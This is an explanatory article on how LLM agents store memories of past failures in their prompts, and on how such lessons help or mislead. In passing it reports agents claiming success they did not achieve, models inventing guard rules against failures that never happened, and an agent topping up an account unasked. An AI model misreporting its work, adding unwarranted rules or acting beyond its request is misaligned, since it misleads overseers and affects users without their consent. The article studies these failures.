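# Memories of past failures in a language model's prompt: when they help and when they hurt

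## From a failed attempt to text in the prompt

A failure memory is stored text from a language model's failed attempt at a task, added to the model's prompt for a later task. It may be the failed attempt itself, a short note on what went wrong, or a rule that forbids the mistake. Researchers test such memories on coding, web browsing, customer service and simulated household chores, where similar tasks recur and a system without memory tends to repeat its errors. The memories often help, but they can also cause errors the model would not otherwise have made.

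Text is stored because a language model's weights do not change as it answers requests. A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the very large set of numbers, set in training, that its behaviour depends on. What a model knows from training alone is its trained-in knowledge (research papers usually write "parametric knowledge"). Anything else has to reach the model through its context, or prompt, which is all the text it reads before it produces its next output. As a result, *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes, a system that works out a difficult request today starts from zero when the same request comes in tomorrow.

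Developers could retrain the model after each mistake, but Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent memory, list what that costs: training infrastructure, a fresh round of safety evaluation, and the risk that new training erases old abilities. Many developers also build on models whose weights the owner keeps private. So they leave the weights alone and change the text. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a study of such systems, contains a formula for this, which in slightly simplified notation runs:

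y ~ f_θ( x ⊕ ψ(M; q) )

Here y is the model's output, θ the weights, x the current input, M the store of memories and q a search query. ψ(M; q) is the text that q retrieves from M, and ⊕ joins it to the input, usually by placing one after the other. The weights are the same with and without memory, so memory changes the output only through ψ.

Most systems that use failure memories are agents. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts in steps, using tools and reading the results. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Software called a harness builds the prompt, runs the tool calls and records the results. The full record of the agent's actions and observations on one task is called its trajectory. Once the context is cleared, the facts the agent established are lost unless the harness has saved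 them.

Researchers began saving lessons from failures this way in 2023. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent write a reflection on each failed attempt and read its last one to three reflections before trying the same task again. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had a model compare failed with successful attempts and keep a running list of general rules to use on new tasks.

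### The attempt, the label and three ways to store it

The path from a mistake to a later answer has six stages: an attempt, a label for its outcome, storage, retrieval, insertion into a prompt, and a new attempt. A constructed example illustrates them.

An agent handles customer requests for an online shop. A customer wants a refund for an order placed on 25 March 2026. The agent calls the shop's refund tool and writes the date as 25-03-2026. The tool accepts only dates that start with the year, and it returns the error "invalid date" without naming the required format. The agent apologises to the customer and ends the conversation without issuing the refund.

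This kind of trap occurs in real tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of a support-ticket tool whose formal description includes a due date but doesn't specify whether to write it as 2024-11-06, "Nov 6, 2024" or a longer timestamp. Such gaps can lead to malformed calls.

Next, something has to label the attempt a failure. The agent's own closing message is a poor guide because, as Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents notes, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In a benchmark, a program can check the database against the right answer. In daily use there is often no answer key, so *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a memory system from Google and university researchers, has a language model read the trajectory and decide. This judge was right 72.7 percent of the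 time on a set of web-shopping tasks. In tests with simulated judges, the agent's success rate hardly changed as the judge's accuracy varied between 70 and 90 percent.

Then comes storage. The refund failure can enter the store in three forms:

| Form | Text that may enter a later prompt (constructed) |
|---|---|
| Failure record | `refund(order="A-118", date="25-03-2026")` → `error: invalid date` |
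| Lesson | The refund tool rejects dates with the day first. Use another format there. |
| Preventive rule | Never write dates day-first. |

A failure record is the failed attempt itself, kept word for word, with or without its error message. A lesson is a short statement, inferred from one or more attempts, of what to do or avoid. A preventive rule, or negative constraint, is an instruction that forbids something. The record contains only what happened. The lesson adds a guess, not found in the error message, that the day's position caused the failure, and the rule no longer mentions the refund tool.

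That loss matters when a second customer asks for a courier to collect a parcel on 28 April, and the courier tool accepts only day-first dates. The preventive rule forbids the one format that works. The lesson does no harm if the model applies it only within its stated scope. The failure record shows a date in the format the courier tool requires, next to an error message.

Systems differ in how much of an attempt they keep. Ouyang and colleagues consider raw trajectories too long and noisy to use directly, so they have a model distil each one into at most three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some content. Tablan and colleagues allow one rule per attempt, in the form "when this situation, then that action". If the agent has learned only that it failed, and not what the right answer was, the rule may include what to avoid but not a supposedly correct action. That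 restriction is sensible in the refund case, because the agent has good evidence that 25-03-2026 does not work and none that 2026-03-25 does.

### Retrieval by similarity

A store that grows with every task soon holds more than a prompt should. Anthropic's guide describes "context rot", in which a model recalls any particular piece of its context less accurately as the context grows. Some systems still insert everything, as Zhao and colleagues did with their rule list. Most insert only a selection, which they choose in a step called retrieval. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), systems usually search the store by similarity, rank the results and put the best into the prompt.

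It relies on embeddings. An embedding model, a separate neural network, turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The harness computes a vector m for each stored task in advance and a vector q for the new task when it arrives. The standard measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

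The dot product q · m is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the failed refund task has the vector m = (3, 4), its length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

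- A new refund request has q = (4, 3), also of length 5. The product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.
- The courier request has q = (12, 5), of length 13. The product is 12×3 + 5×4 = 56, and the cosine is 56/65, about 0.86.
- A request to translate a product description has q = (4, −3). The product is 12 − 12 = 0, and so is the cosine.

Many systems discard memories below a minimum similarity, including *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), which equips small models with memories from a larger one. With a minimum of 0.8, the refund memory goes into the prompt for the new refund request, as intended, but also into the prompt for the courier request. The similarity is computed correctly, since both requests involve the same shop, an order and a date to fill in. They differ in the format each tool accepts, which appears in neither text.

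A designer must also choose how many memories to retrieve. Ouyang and colleagues embed the task description and, by default, retrieve the one past experience most similar to it by cosine similarity. They tested other numbers on the 187 shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, with an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent solved 39.0 percent of the tasks without memory, 49.7 percent with one retrieved experience, 46.0 with two, 45.5 with three and 44.4 with four. They suspect that additional experiences introduce conflicts or noise.

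### Insertion and the new attempt

Ouyang and colleagues paste the selected text into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the top of the context, and introduce it as material "that may be helpful to solve the task". In the same passage, they ask the agent to discuss at every step, before it acts, whether it wants to use each item.

Systems differ more in when they insert a memory than in how they word it. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a harness for personal assistants, argues for inserting memory before work begins, because an agent may violate a constraint before seeing it. *Agent Memory Distillation* adds advice on how to call a particular tool to the error message, only after a call has failed. In Tablan and colleagues' system, nothing is inserted automatically, and the agent searches the store when it chooses to. For the shop, inserting the refund memory at the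 start would prevent a second rejected refund call. Inserting it after an error would allow that extra call, but the memory would not appear during the courier request, provided the agent got the date right on its own.

Once the harness has inserted a memory, it no longer controls how the model uses the text. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) separate the supply of memory (writing, storing, retrieving, inserting) from its consumption, and argue that most research has looked only at supply. A model may ignore a useful memory, follow it too literally, or apply it again when the situation has changed. In each case, the model produces a new trajectory, which gets its own label and may also enter the store.

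### Gain, regression and chance

Comparing the share of tasks solved with and without memory shows only the net effect, which combines the tasks that memory helped the agent solve with those it caused the agent to fail. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, therefore count the two separately. They run the agent three times on each task without memory and take the majority outcome, B, which is 1 for solved and 0 for failed. Then they run it with memory and record the outcome M of each run.

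Gain = Pr(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = Pr(M = 0 | B = 1)

Gain is the rate at which adding memory turns the model's failures into successes, and regression is the rate at which it turns successes into failures.

Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks without memory (the numbers are invented). With memory, it solves 16 of the 40 tasks it used to fail, a gain of 40 percent, and fails 6 of the 60 it used to solve, a regression of 10 percent. It now solves 54 + 16 = 70 tasks, ten more than before, but if each task is a customer's problem, six customers no longer get a fix they would have had. Another memory that helped the agent solve 10 of the tasks it used to fail, and caused no new failures, would also bring the total to 70, and for most purposes it would be better.

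Whether a memory helps also depends on how good the agent is without it. If the first memory had the same rates with a stronger agent that solves 90 of the 100 tasks unaided, the agent would gain 40 percent of the 10 tasks it had failed, which is 4, and lose 10 percent of the 90 it had solved, which is 9. Its total would drop to 85.

Some of these changes would happen without memory, because agents can behave differently from run to run. In *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, five runs of one unchanged setup gave the same verdict every time on only 16 of 32 test cases. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories on a standard set of software bugs and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The variation persisted even at temperature 0, the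 setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Ouyang and colleagues saw a fall from 49.7 to 44.4 percent between one and four retrieved experiences, which is within that range, though luck is a less likely explanation because the score fell at every step.

The rerun baseline measures how often outcomes change when the model runs again without memory. Lee and colleagues run three more trials without memory and score them against the same B, with the same two formulas. Suppose that in the invented case these reruns solve 4 of the 40 failed tasks and fail 3 of the 60 solved ones. Chance then accounts for 10 of the 40 points of gain and 5 of the 10 points of regression, leaving 30 points of gain and 5 points of regression attributable to memory. Regression can also fall below the baseline, as it did for the memory system that Lee and colleagues built (4.5 percent against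 9.7). In that case, the agent fails previously solved tasks less often with memory than when it runs again without it.

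## How a lesson is drawn from a failure, and how it comes out wrong

### One outcome for many actions

In the refund example, the record fits at least three explanations, even though the error "invalid date" came straight after the faulty call. The tool may reject dates with the day first. It may accept that format but reject this particular date, because the period for returns has ended. Or the rejected call may have mattered little, and the refund failed because the agent apologised instead of trying another format. Each explanation leads to a different lesson: change the format, check the return period, or try again after an error.

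A trajectory normally has a single label, success or failure, for everything the agent did, so whoever writes a lesson from it has to guess which action decided the outcome. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. An action caused the failure if the agent would have succeeded by choosing differently at that step. The trajectory doesn't show whether the agent would have, because it contains only the choice the agent made.

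Extra runs could help identify which action caused a failure. A developer could restart the agent at a given step, force a different action and see whether the outcome changes. Testing one alternative for each of 20 actions, with five repeats of each to average out chance, would take 100 extra runs for one failure. The search would still miss pairs of mistakes. If the agent used both a wrong date format and a wrong order number, correcting either one alone would leave the refund unpaid.

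The lesson writer must also guess how broadly the lesson applies, and the refund run gives no evidence for or against a rule that covers every tool. The same problems arise when deciding which actions to repeat from a successful run, because some were unnecessary and others worked only because of the circumstances.

### How WikiTrace turns a run into lessons

Most memory systems have a language model make these guesses and show the agent only the result. Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace, a memory system that also gives the agent the run behind each lesson. Its lesson writer, which they call a compiler, is a language model that receives a task, the agent's full trajectory and the label, but no correct solution.

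For a failed run, the compiler first writes a diagnosis that lists decisions the agent made or failed to make, each with the observation that supposedly shows the decision went wrong. It then writes at most three lessons, which the researchers call "insights". Each has a title, one or two sentences on what to do, and a statement of when the advice does and doesn't apply. The prompt for failed runs includes a reminder that the agent may have completed most of the task, because the label doesn't show how far it got.

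For the refund, the diagnosis might name the date format as the bad decision and cite "invalid date" as the supporting observation. Asking for such an observation discourages blaming causes that nothing in the run supports, but it doesn't help choose between explanations that fit the same observation. Lee and colleagues treat the diagnoses as interpretations, not verified causes.

WikiTrace therefore links each insight to the diagnosis, and both to the unedited trajectory. It never merges, edits or deletes an insight, so the stored insights can contradict each other. When a new task arrives, the agent sees all the insights in its first message, together with pointers to the three most similar past runs. It can open the stored files with ordinary search and reading tools. WikiTrace instructs it to do so when an insight lacks a needed detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another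 insight, and again whenever an action fails. The instructions also include a warning that the model diagnosing a failed run had to guess which turn was at fault, "and that guess is often wrong".

### Why agents fail with memory on tasks they can solve

To find out how lessons mislead, Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent solved a task in all three runs without memory but failed it with memory. The cases came from five memory methods, including WikiTrace itself. A language model acting as judge compared each failed run with a successful memory-free run of the same task and looked for the first turn where the failed run diverged in a way that led to the failure. The judge could attribute the failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item or the agent followed an item's steps where the memory-free run did something else.

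| Cause of the failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 | A rule misstated when a household task ends |
| A sound item, applied outside its scope | 41 | After reading advice on answering requests by text, an agent sent a message nobody had asked for |
| A sound item, misread or stretched | 45 | From a rule that items in an order can change only once, an agent inferred that the address can change repeatedly |
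| A sound item, followed although a better one was available | 28 | An agent followed a rule on finding contacts, ignored one on paging through long lists, and missed a friend |
| No link to memory | 171 | An agent topped up a payment account unasked, and no stored rule mentioned top-ups |

The agent had followed a memory item in 184 of the 355 cases, or 52 percent. Wrong items accounted for 31 of the 101 failures under ExpeL, which keeps a list of general rules, but only 2 of the 68 under Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures taken from successful runs.

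One of ExpeL's wrong rules concerned lamps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. According to the rule, the task of looking at an object under a lamp is finished once the lamp is on and the object is at the lamp's location, either on the surface or in the agent's hand. In fact, the agent has to be holding the object. When asked to look at a vase under a desk lamp, the agent with this rule in its prompt switched on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task finished. It solved the same task without memory.

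One of the runs used to write this rule contradicts it. In that run, the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil on the desk beside it, but the episode didn't end until turn 8, when the agent picked the pencil up. ExpeL added the words about the surface while processing the batch that included this run. In this experiment ExpeL learned only from successes, so the lesson writer made the error even though the runs were labeled as successes.

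In the 171 cases with no link to memory, the agent may have failed by chance, even though it had solved each task three times. An agent that solves a task 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of solving it three times in a row, and will still fail the next run one time in five. The judge's count is also approximate, because it is based on the agent's written reasoning. An agent may be influenced by an item it never mentions, or mention one that made no difference.

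### How much of the regression is chance

Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including ALFWorld, simulated science experiments, Minecraft crafting puzzles, everyday jobs done through phone and web apps, and customer service for a shop. The agent ran on DeepSeek's V4 Flash model. Every method built its memory once, from the same runs without memory, and then left it unchanged. The comparison closest to WikiTrace, "insights only", supplied the same insights without the source runs or the instruction to consult them.

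| | No memory | Insights only | WikiTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |
| Regression (percent) | 9.7, on rerun | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Gain above the rerun baseline (points) | 0 | 27 | 35 |

The 9.7 in the middle row is the rerun baseline. Agent Workflow Memory, ExpeL and ReasoningBank had regression rates near or above that figure, so chance could account for most of the damage they appear to do. The wrong items may still be harmful, because a memory can break some tasks and make the agent more consistent on others, leaving a total near the baseline. Only WikiTrace had a regression rate whose 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below that of the reruns.

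Across the five benchmarks, the agent without memory usually solved 649 of the 821 test tasks and failed the other 172. In an average run, WikiTrace solved about 113 of those 172 and failed 26 of the 649. With insights only, the agent solved 98 of the 172 and failed 39 of the 649. Nearly half of WikiTrace's gain came from the crafting puzzles, where the agent had the most room to improve. In customer service, WikiTrace was the only method to score higher than the agent without memory, at 88.2 compared with 86.8, and that difference was smaller than the variation between WikiTrace's own runs.

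Lee and colleagues attribute WikiTrace's lead over using insights alone to the source runs, and some results support this explanation. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent had hit an obstacle and opened past runs to find a specific fact. In the crafting puzzles, for example, an insight from a failed run wrongly ruled out a valid procedure that another insight recommended. The agent using WikiTrace opened the successful run, saw that the procedure worked and solved the task, while the agent that had only insights followed the wrong one.

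But WikiTrace also led by 0.6 to 12.4 points in runs where the agent opened no diagnosis or trajectory. In those runs the agent reported using 19 to 28 percent fewer insights. Its instructions also differed, so part of the benefit may come from the warning about bad guesses making the agent more cautious. A test with the warning but without the files would separate the effect of the warning from that of the files.

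Lessons from failed runs were both more useful and riskier. On the crafting and science tasks, memory built only from failures gave better scores than memory built only from successes, and memory built from both did best. But when the memory held only insights, regression was highest for insights drawn only from failures, at 9.3 percent for crafting and 9.4 percent for science. Access to the source runs lowered these rates to 7.1 and 8.9 percent.

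### What repeated rewriting does to a lesson

WikiTrace doesn't change an insight after the compiler writes it. Many other systems have a model revise the whole store as new runs come in, merging similar lessons and rewording old ones, a process researchers call consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation under conditions where there was no need to guess what went wrong.

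The researchers used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. Their puzzles came from six families, such as "change only the largest object" or "keep only what lies inside a frame". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of them without memory. The researchers then had it build a memory from those same puzzles, one at a time, with the correct solution in view at every update. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When the model instead wrote its memory from the whole set in a single update, it still solved all 19.

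The fall from 100 percent exaggerates the damage, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved, some of them perhaps by luck. They got a fairer comparison by repeating the experiment ten times on 33 such puzzles. The model solved an average of 58.5 percent per run without memory, 55.1 percent after one round of memory updates, and 38.5 percent after ten. The drop after one round is within the variation between runs, but the drop after ten is far outside it.

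Even after one round, however, the memory had made the model more consistent. Without memory, it had solved each of the 33 puzzles at least once in ten tries. With memory, it solved 22 of them about 83 percent of the time and never solved the other 11.

A model can lose useful lessons as it repeatedly revises its memory. In one test, GPT-5-mini revised its memory 50 times while seeing a single puzzle, whose rule was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute" and no longer mentioned size. In another test, ten passes over 19 puzzles from six families left GPT-5.4 with a single entry, about frames and hollowed-out shapes. It then applied this entry to a puzzle whose rule was to erase everything of one colour and failed all ten test grids, though it solved all ten without memory.

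Zhang and colleagues also tested which step of the update does the harm. On their stream of puzzles, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2 percent when it could rewrite old entries, 50.0 when it could only add new ones, and 70.0 when it could only add and also couldn't see earlier entries while writing. With the raw solved examples and no lessons, it scored 76.6. They single out rewriting as the most damaging step, but in these figures hiding the earlier entries improved the score more than preventing rewrites did. This suggests that an early mistake does much of its harm by influencing the lessons written after it.

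The same pattern appeared with stronger models. When a general coding agent was free to inspect, revise and delete its own memories, its score rose at first and then fell with each of four models. With GPT-5.5, it rose from 78 percent without memory to a peak of 80 percent, then fell to 68 percent after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40 to 58 percent, then fell to 48 percent, still above where it started.

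In a run of 200 puzzles, the researchers let GPT-5.4 see its failed solutions as well as its successful ones when it updated its memory. They expected it to discard bad lessons, but it drew new bad lessons from the failures. Two of the five entries left at the end described the same type of puzzle, in which one stroke of a letter-like shape is shifted to "normalize" it. None of the six puzzle families contains such a rule. The researchers traced it to a line of code, repeated in failed solutions, that erased the leftmost cell of a row. GPT-5.4 had taken this recurring mistake for a deliberate technique and written step-by-step instructions for it.

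### Rules against failures that never happened

The failures with the letter-like shapes were at least real. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what a model does when there is no failure to explain. It covers systems in which a language model improves an agent's harness by adding guards, which are pieces of code that block or repair certain actions. A guard is a preventive rule that software enforces, whereas a rule in a prompt works only if the agent follows it.

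The researchers gave five models the logs of twelve short board games and a menu of four guards, one of which blocks "a special-rule violation". The log marked each move as legal or illegal, and a program determined which violations had really occurred. Each model chose twelve times per condition, for a total of 60 runs. The models switched on the special-rule guard in all 60 runs when the logs contained a real special-rule violation, and in none when every move was legal and no square occurred twice in a game.

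In a third set of logs every move was also legal, but in some games the player had moved to the same square more than once. The models switched on the special-rule guard in 15 of 60 runs. In one explanation, the model cited "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, though many board games do. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two of the five models never made the mistake, so the 25 percent rate can't be generalized to other models.

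The invented failure depended on three conditions, and removing any one of them brought the count to zero:

- The pattern had to resemble a familiar rule. Other regularities, such as moves that kept to one column, never triggered the guard in 180 runs.
- The instructions had to presuppose failure. The original wording told the model that it was looking at "failing games" and should remove the failures. Wording that spoke of "logged games" produced no invented rules.
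- The list of rules had to be open. One added sentence, to the effect that the legality marks were complete and the game had no hidden rules, was enough to prevent the error.

Repetition weakened these safeguards. Wang and colleagues also ran a loop in which a model could add guards over four rounds but never remove one. The instructions no longer presupposed failure and each prompt displayed a perfect score, but the invented guard was still in place in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. When they required the model to cite a game in which the failure had occurred, and had a program check the citation, the invented guard appeared in none of the runs. In logs with real failures, the models still added the guards they needed every time.

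The invented guard did no harm in the game because it had nothing to block. The effect of a written rule in a prompt is less predictable, since the agent reads it on every task and may act on it. Lesson writers work under conditions similar to those in this experiment, because their instructions assume a failure and they rarely have a complete list of the environment's rules. If a successful run is mislabeled as a failure, the lesson writer, like GLM-5.1, looks for the cause of a failure that did not happen. Requiring the writer to cite a specific observation, as WikiTrace's diagnosis does, helps only if something checks that the observation supports the writer's claim.

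### A rule that shapes its own evidence

So far the errors enter a lesson when a model writes or rewrites it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a way for an error to return after its original lesson is gone. They call it error reproduction, and it takes three steps:

stored rule → run made under that rule → new rule inferred from the run

In the shop, suppose an agent has stored the rule "never write dates day-first". When it books a courier, it writes the year first, the courier tool rejects the call, and the agent gives up. Its reasoning in that run includes "I must avoid day-first dates". A lesson writer that reads the run later may restate the rule or conclude that the courier tool doesn't work. Deleting the original rule leaves both the run and the new lesson in place.

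The evidence that this happens is correlational. The three researchers flagged a stored rule as suspect if agents did at least five percentage points worse on test tasks where they had retrieved it than on tasks where they hadn't. In most of six combinations of model and benchmark, rules derived from runs with a suspect rule in the prompt were themselves suspect more often than other derived rules. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern with no inherited error, because agents retrieve rules about hard tasks when they face hard tasks, which would make both the old rule and the new one look bad. The researchers state that their data can't establish a causal effect, and they had no counts of how many rules were in each group.

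One experiment tested the immediate effect of bad lessons on 30 tasks in phone and web apps. The agent succeeded on 40 percent of the tasks when given correct procedures, 23 percent when given none and 20 percent when given deliberately wrong ones. The difference between having no procedures and having wrong ones is about one task, so in this small test the wrong procedures did little harm beyond depriving the agent of the right ones. The experiment did not examine what new lessons a model would draw from the runs with wrong procedures.

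### Guidance for one task only

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou propose to fix this by not storing lessons. Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps the trajectories and outcomes of past runs. When a task arrives, it retrieves similar runs, has a model write guidance for that task, and deletes the guidance afterwards. The guidance can be a set of patterns to imitate, a general strategy, or a list of things to avoid. The model infers the things to avoid from up to five failed runs and, if available, one successful run for contrast. The system can also skip the guidance and put the retrieved runs straight into the prompt.

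To choose among these four modes, the system consults its log of past outcomes on similar tasks and gives each mode a score:

score = r + 0.5 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the mode's average result on the similar tasks, weighted towards recent and closely similar ones, with a small deduction for the extra model call. N is the number of past tasks consulted, at most ten, and n is how many of them used this mode. The second term raises the score of modes with few trials. For example, if the avoidance list was used on two of ten tasks with r = 0.65, it scores 0.65 + 0.54 = 1.19. If imitation was used on four with r = 0.10, it scores 0.10 + 0.38 = 0.48, so the system writes an avoidance list.

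Across three benchmarks and three models, agents with Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9 percent of test tasks on average. Agents that retrieved raw trajectories reached 53.5 percent, those that retrieved stored lessons 49.0, and those with both 49.3. A narrower comparison kept the guidance and changed only what happened to it afterwards:

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
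|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, web shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, web shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four cases, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. This is good evidence that storing it was harmful in this system. It doesn't show that error reproduction caused the harm, because stored guidance also enters later prompts directly and can mislead an agent without any loop.

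Screening lessons before storing them had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 judged each new lesson first, an agent with a lesson store improved from 38.7 to 46.0 percent success on web shopping. But adding the lessons that passed to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent.

A system that discards its lessons loses the correct ones too, and must infer a lesson again each time it needs one. Each new inference has the same credit-assignment problem. A wrong diagnosis then directly affects only one task, though the run it spoils stays in the store. WikiTrace keeps its insights, so a wrong one stays available for every later task, and the agent must notice that it needs checking. Its prompt also grows with every run, because it includes all the insights.

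Neither team tested the other's remedy, and their experiments differ in a way that affects the comparison. Lee and colleagues built their memory only from runs made without memory, so no earlier lesson could have shaped the evidence. In a system that learns continuously, the run behind an insight may have followed a wrong rule. An agent that opens the record of that run will see an earlier agent following the same rule, and will have to check what the environment returned rather than rely on the earlier agent's reasoning.

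## Whether stored lessons reduce repeated mistakes

A correct lesson matters only if it changes a later outcome. In the shop, a lesson about date formats ought to help if the identical refund request returns, for example because the developers run it every night as a test. It may also help when another customer asks for a refund on a different order. It can't help when someone wants a product description translated, and there it may distract the agent.

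Studies often combine these cases into one success rate over a stream of tasks. That rate can rise even if the agent keeps repeating an old mistake, because it may be improving on other tasks. The rate also doesn't separate the lesson's effect from chance, so researchers need to compare the agent with one that retries without the lesson.

### When the same task returns

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*. In their system, Self-Direction, an agent reflects on its failed attempt and writes up to 24 short examples, each pairing an instruction with a better response. The agent is told only that it failed and roughly how, such as by running out of steps or giving a wrong answer, and is never shown the right answer.

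Self-Direction then stores the lesson in weights instead of text. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can load alongside the model's own and later remove. Building one takes about eight minutes on a single graphics processor. Because an adapter takes up no room in the context, these results may overstate how well the same lesson would work as text.

The researchers collected 185 tasks that an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, had failed. Of these, 101 came from GAIA (research questions that need web search and other tools), 44 from Terminal-Bench (jobs on a computer's command line) and 40 from Claw-Eval (office work with simulated email and calendars). The agent met each task three more times, with up to two full attempts each time. The comparison agent had the same number of attempts but kept nothing. Converted from percentages to tasks,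 the results were:

| Of 185 earlier mistakes | Plain retry | Stored lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first return | 42 | 52 |
| Solved at the first and second | 22 | 40 |
| Solved at all three | 18 | 35 |

With a stored lesson, the share of mistakes that the agent avoided on all three returns rose from 9.7 to 18.9 percent. The lesson had less effect on whether the agent corrected a mistake at all (52 tasks with it, 42 without) than on whether the correction lasted. With a lesson, 77 percent of first corrections held through the second return and 67 percent through the third.

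The agent without lessons also appeared to retain corrections, 52 percent through the second return and 43 percent through the third, although it had no way to retain them. Some of the 185 tasks were ones that it usually solves and had happened to fail. Reporting only the 67 percent would therefore overstate the lesson's effect, much as reporting gain without WikiTrace's rerun baseline overstates the effect of memory.

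The benefit was also uneven. GAIA accounted for 13 of the 17 additional tasks solved on all three returns, with 20 against 7. The counts were 7 against 6 on Terminal-Bench and 8 against 5 on Claw-Eval, differences that a few lucky runs could produce. Even with a stored lesson for each mistake, the agent failed 150 of the 185 tasks at least once more.

Written lessons did worse than adapters in the same system. On all 165 GAIA tasks, the agent solved 38.8 percent at the first attempt and 55.8 percent with Self-Direction's adapters. With the reflections in the prompt instead, it solved about 45.5 percent, 10.3 points fewer. When the agent tried each task three times without lessons, it solved 49.7 percent at least once. Written reflections therefore did not beat plain repetition here, though three full attempts probably take more compute than a reflection and a retry.

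Length is part of the problem with text memories. The lessons from the 101 failed GAIA tasks total about 362,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the full failed trajectories total 2.7 million, but the model can read at most 262,144 at once. A system with text memories therefore has to select or condense them, which can drop the lesson that matters. With a condensed file of lessons, the agent recovered 18.1 percent of its initial failures, compared with 27.7 percent with the adapters.

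### Tasks the agent already solves

A growing library could also hurt performance on tasks that need no lesson. Self-Direction avoids this by giving every task to the unchanged model first and loading an adapter only after an attempt fails. On GAIA, the 64 tasks that the agent solved at the first attempt stayed solved, and retries added 28 more. In eight complete runs of Terminal-Bench, the agent without lessons solved 23 of the 89 tasks every time. With Self-Direction, it solved 43 every time, including all of the original 23. Part of that increase comes from the retries, since Self-Direction allowed three attempts per run and the agent without lessons made one.

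This protection works only if something reports the failure. In the experiments, the benchmark's checker did. The shop's agent would need a check of the payment database or a complaint from the customer, because its own closing message is unreliable. A false report of failure would make the agent retry a task it had already solved, with a lesson it didn't need.

Kansal and colleagues also tested whether their system would load the wrong adapter. The system compares the current task's description with those of the tasks behind each adapter, using the same kind of similarity score as text retrieval. With a minimum similarity of 0.55, no task retrieved an adapter from another benchmark. When they lowered the minimum, success rates held until about 0.3, below which adapters from other benchmarks sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The test covered only retries of failed tasks, so it did not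 measure how a stray lesson affects a task that the agent would otherwise have solved.

Most text memories don't have this protection, because the harness inserts them before the first attempt. The system that comes closest adds advice about a tool only after a call to that tool has failed.

### New tasks of the same kind

Few users bring back exactly the same request, so a lesson's value depends mostly on whether it helps with new tasks that resemble old ones. ReasoningBank targets that case. Its judge labels each run a success or a failure based on the trajectory, the final state of the webpage and the agent's answer. The same model then writes the memory items, with separate instructions for each outcome. After a success, it explains why the approach worked, and after a failure, it reflects on the cause and writes a lesson or a way to prevent the error. Under the instructions, the advice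 shouldn't be tied to a particular website or request. The system adds the new items to the store without editing old ones.

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent failed a shopping task because its vague search returned too many products. The system drew advice from that run about refining search terms and using the site's filters, and this advice later helped the agent avoid the same error.

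On the 684 tasks of WebArena, the memory raised the success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points, depending on which of three models ran the agent. Because it helped with all three, the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain how much of the gain came from failures. On the 187 shopping tasks, Ouyang and colleagues built the memory once from successful runs alone and once from all runs. They did the same with Synapse, which stores past trajectories as examples, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures. Without memory, the agent solved 39.0 percent of them.

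| Memory system | Successful runs only | Successful and failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6 | 41.7 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5 | 49.7 |

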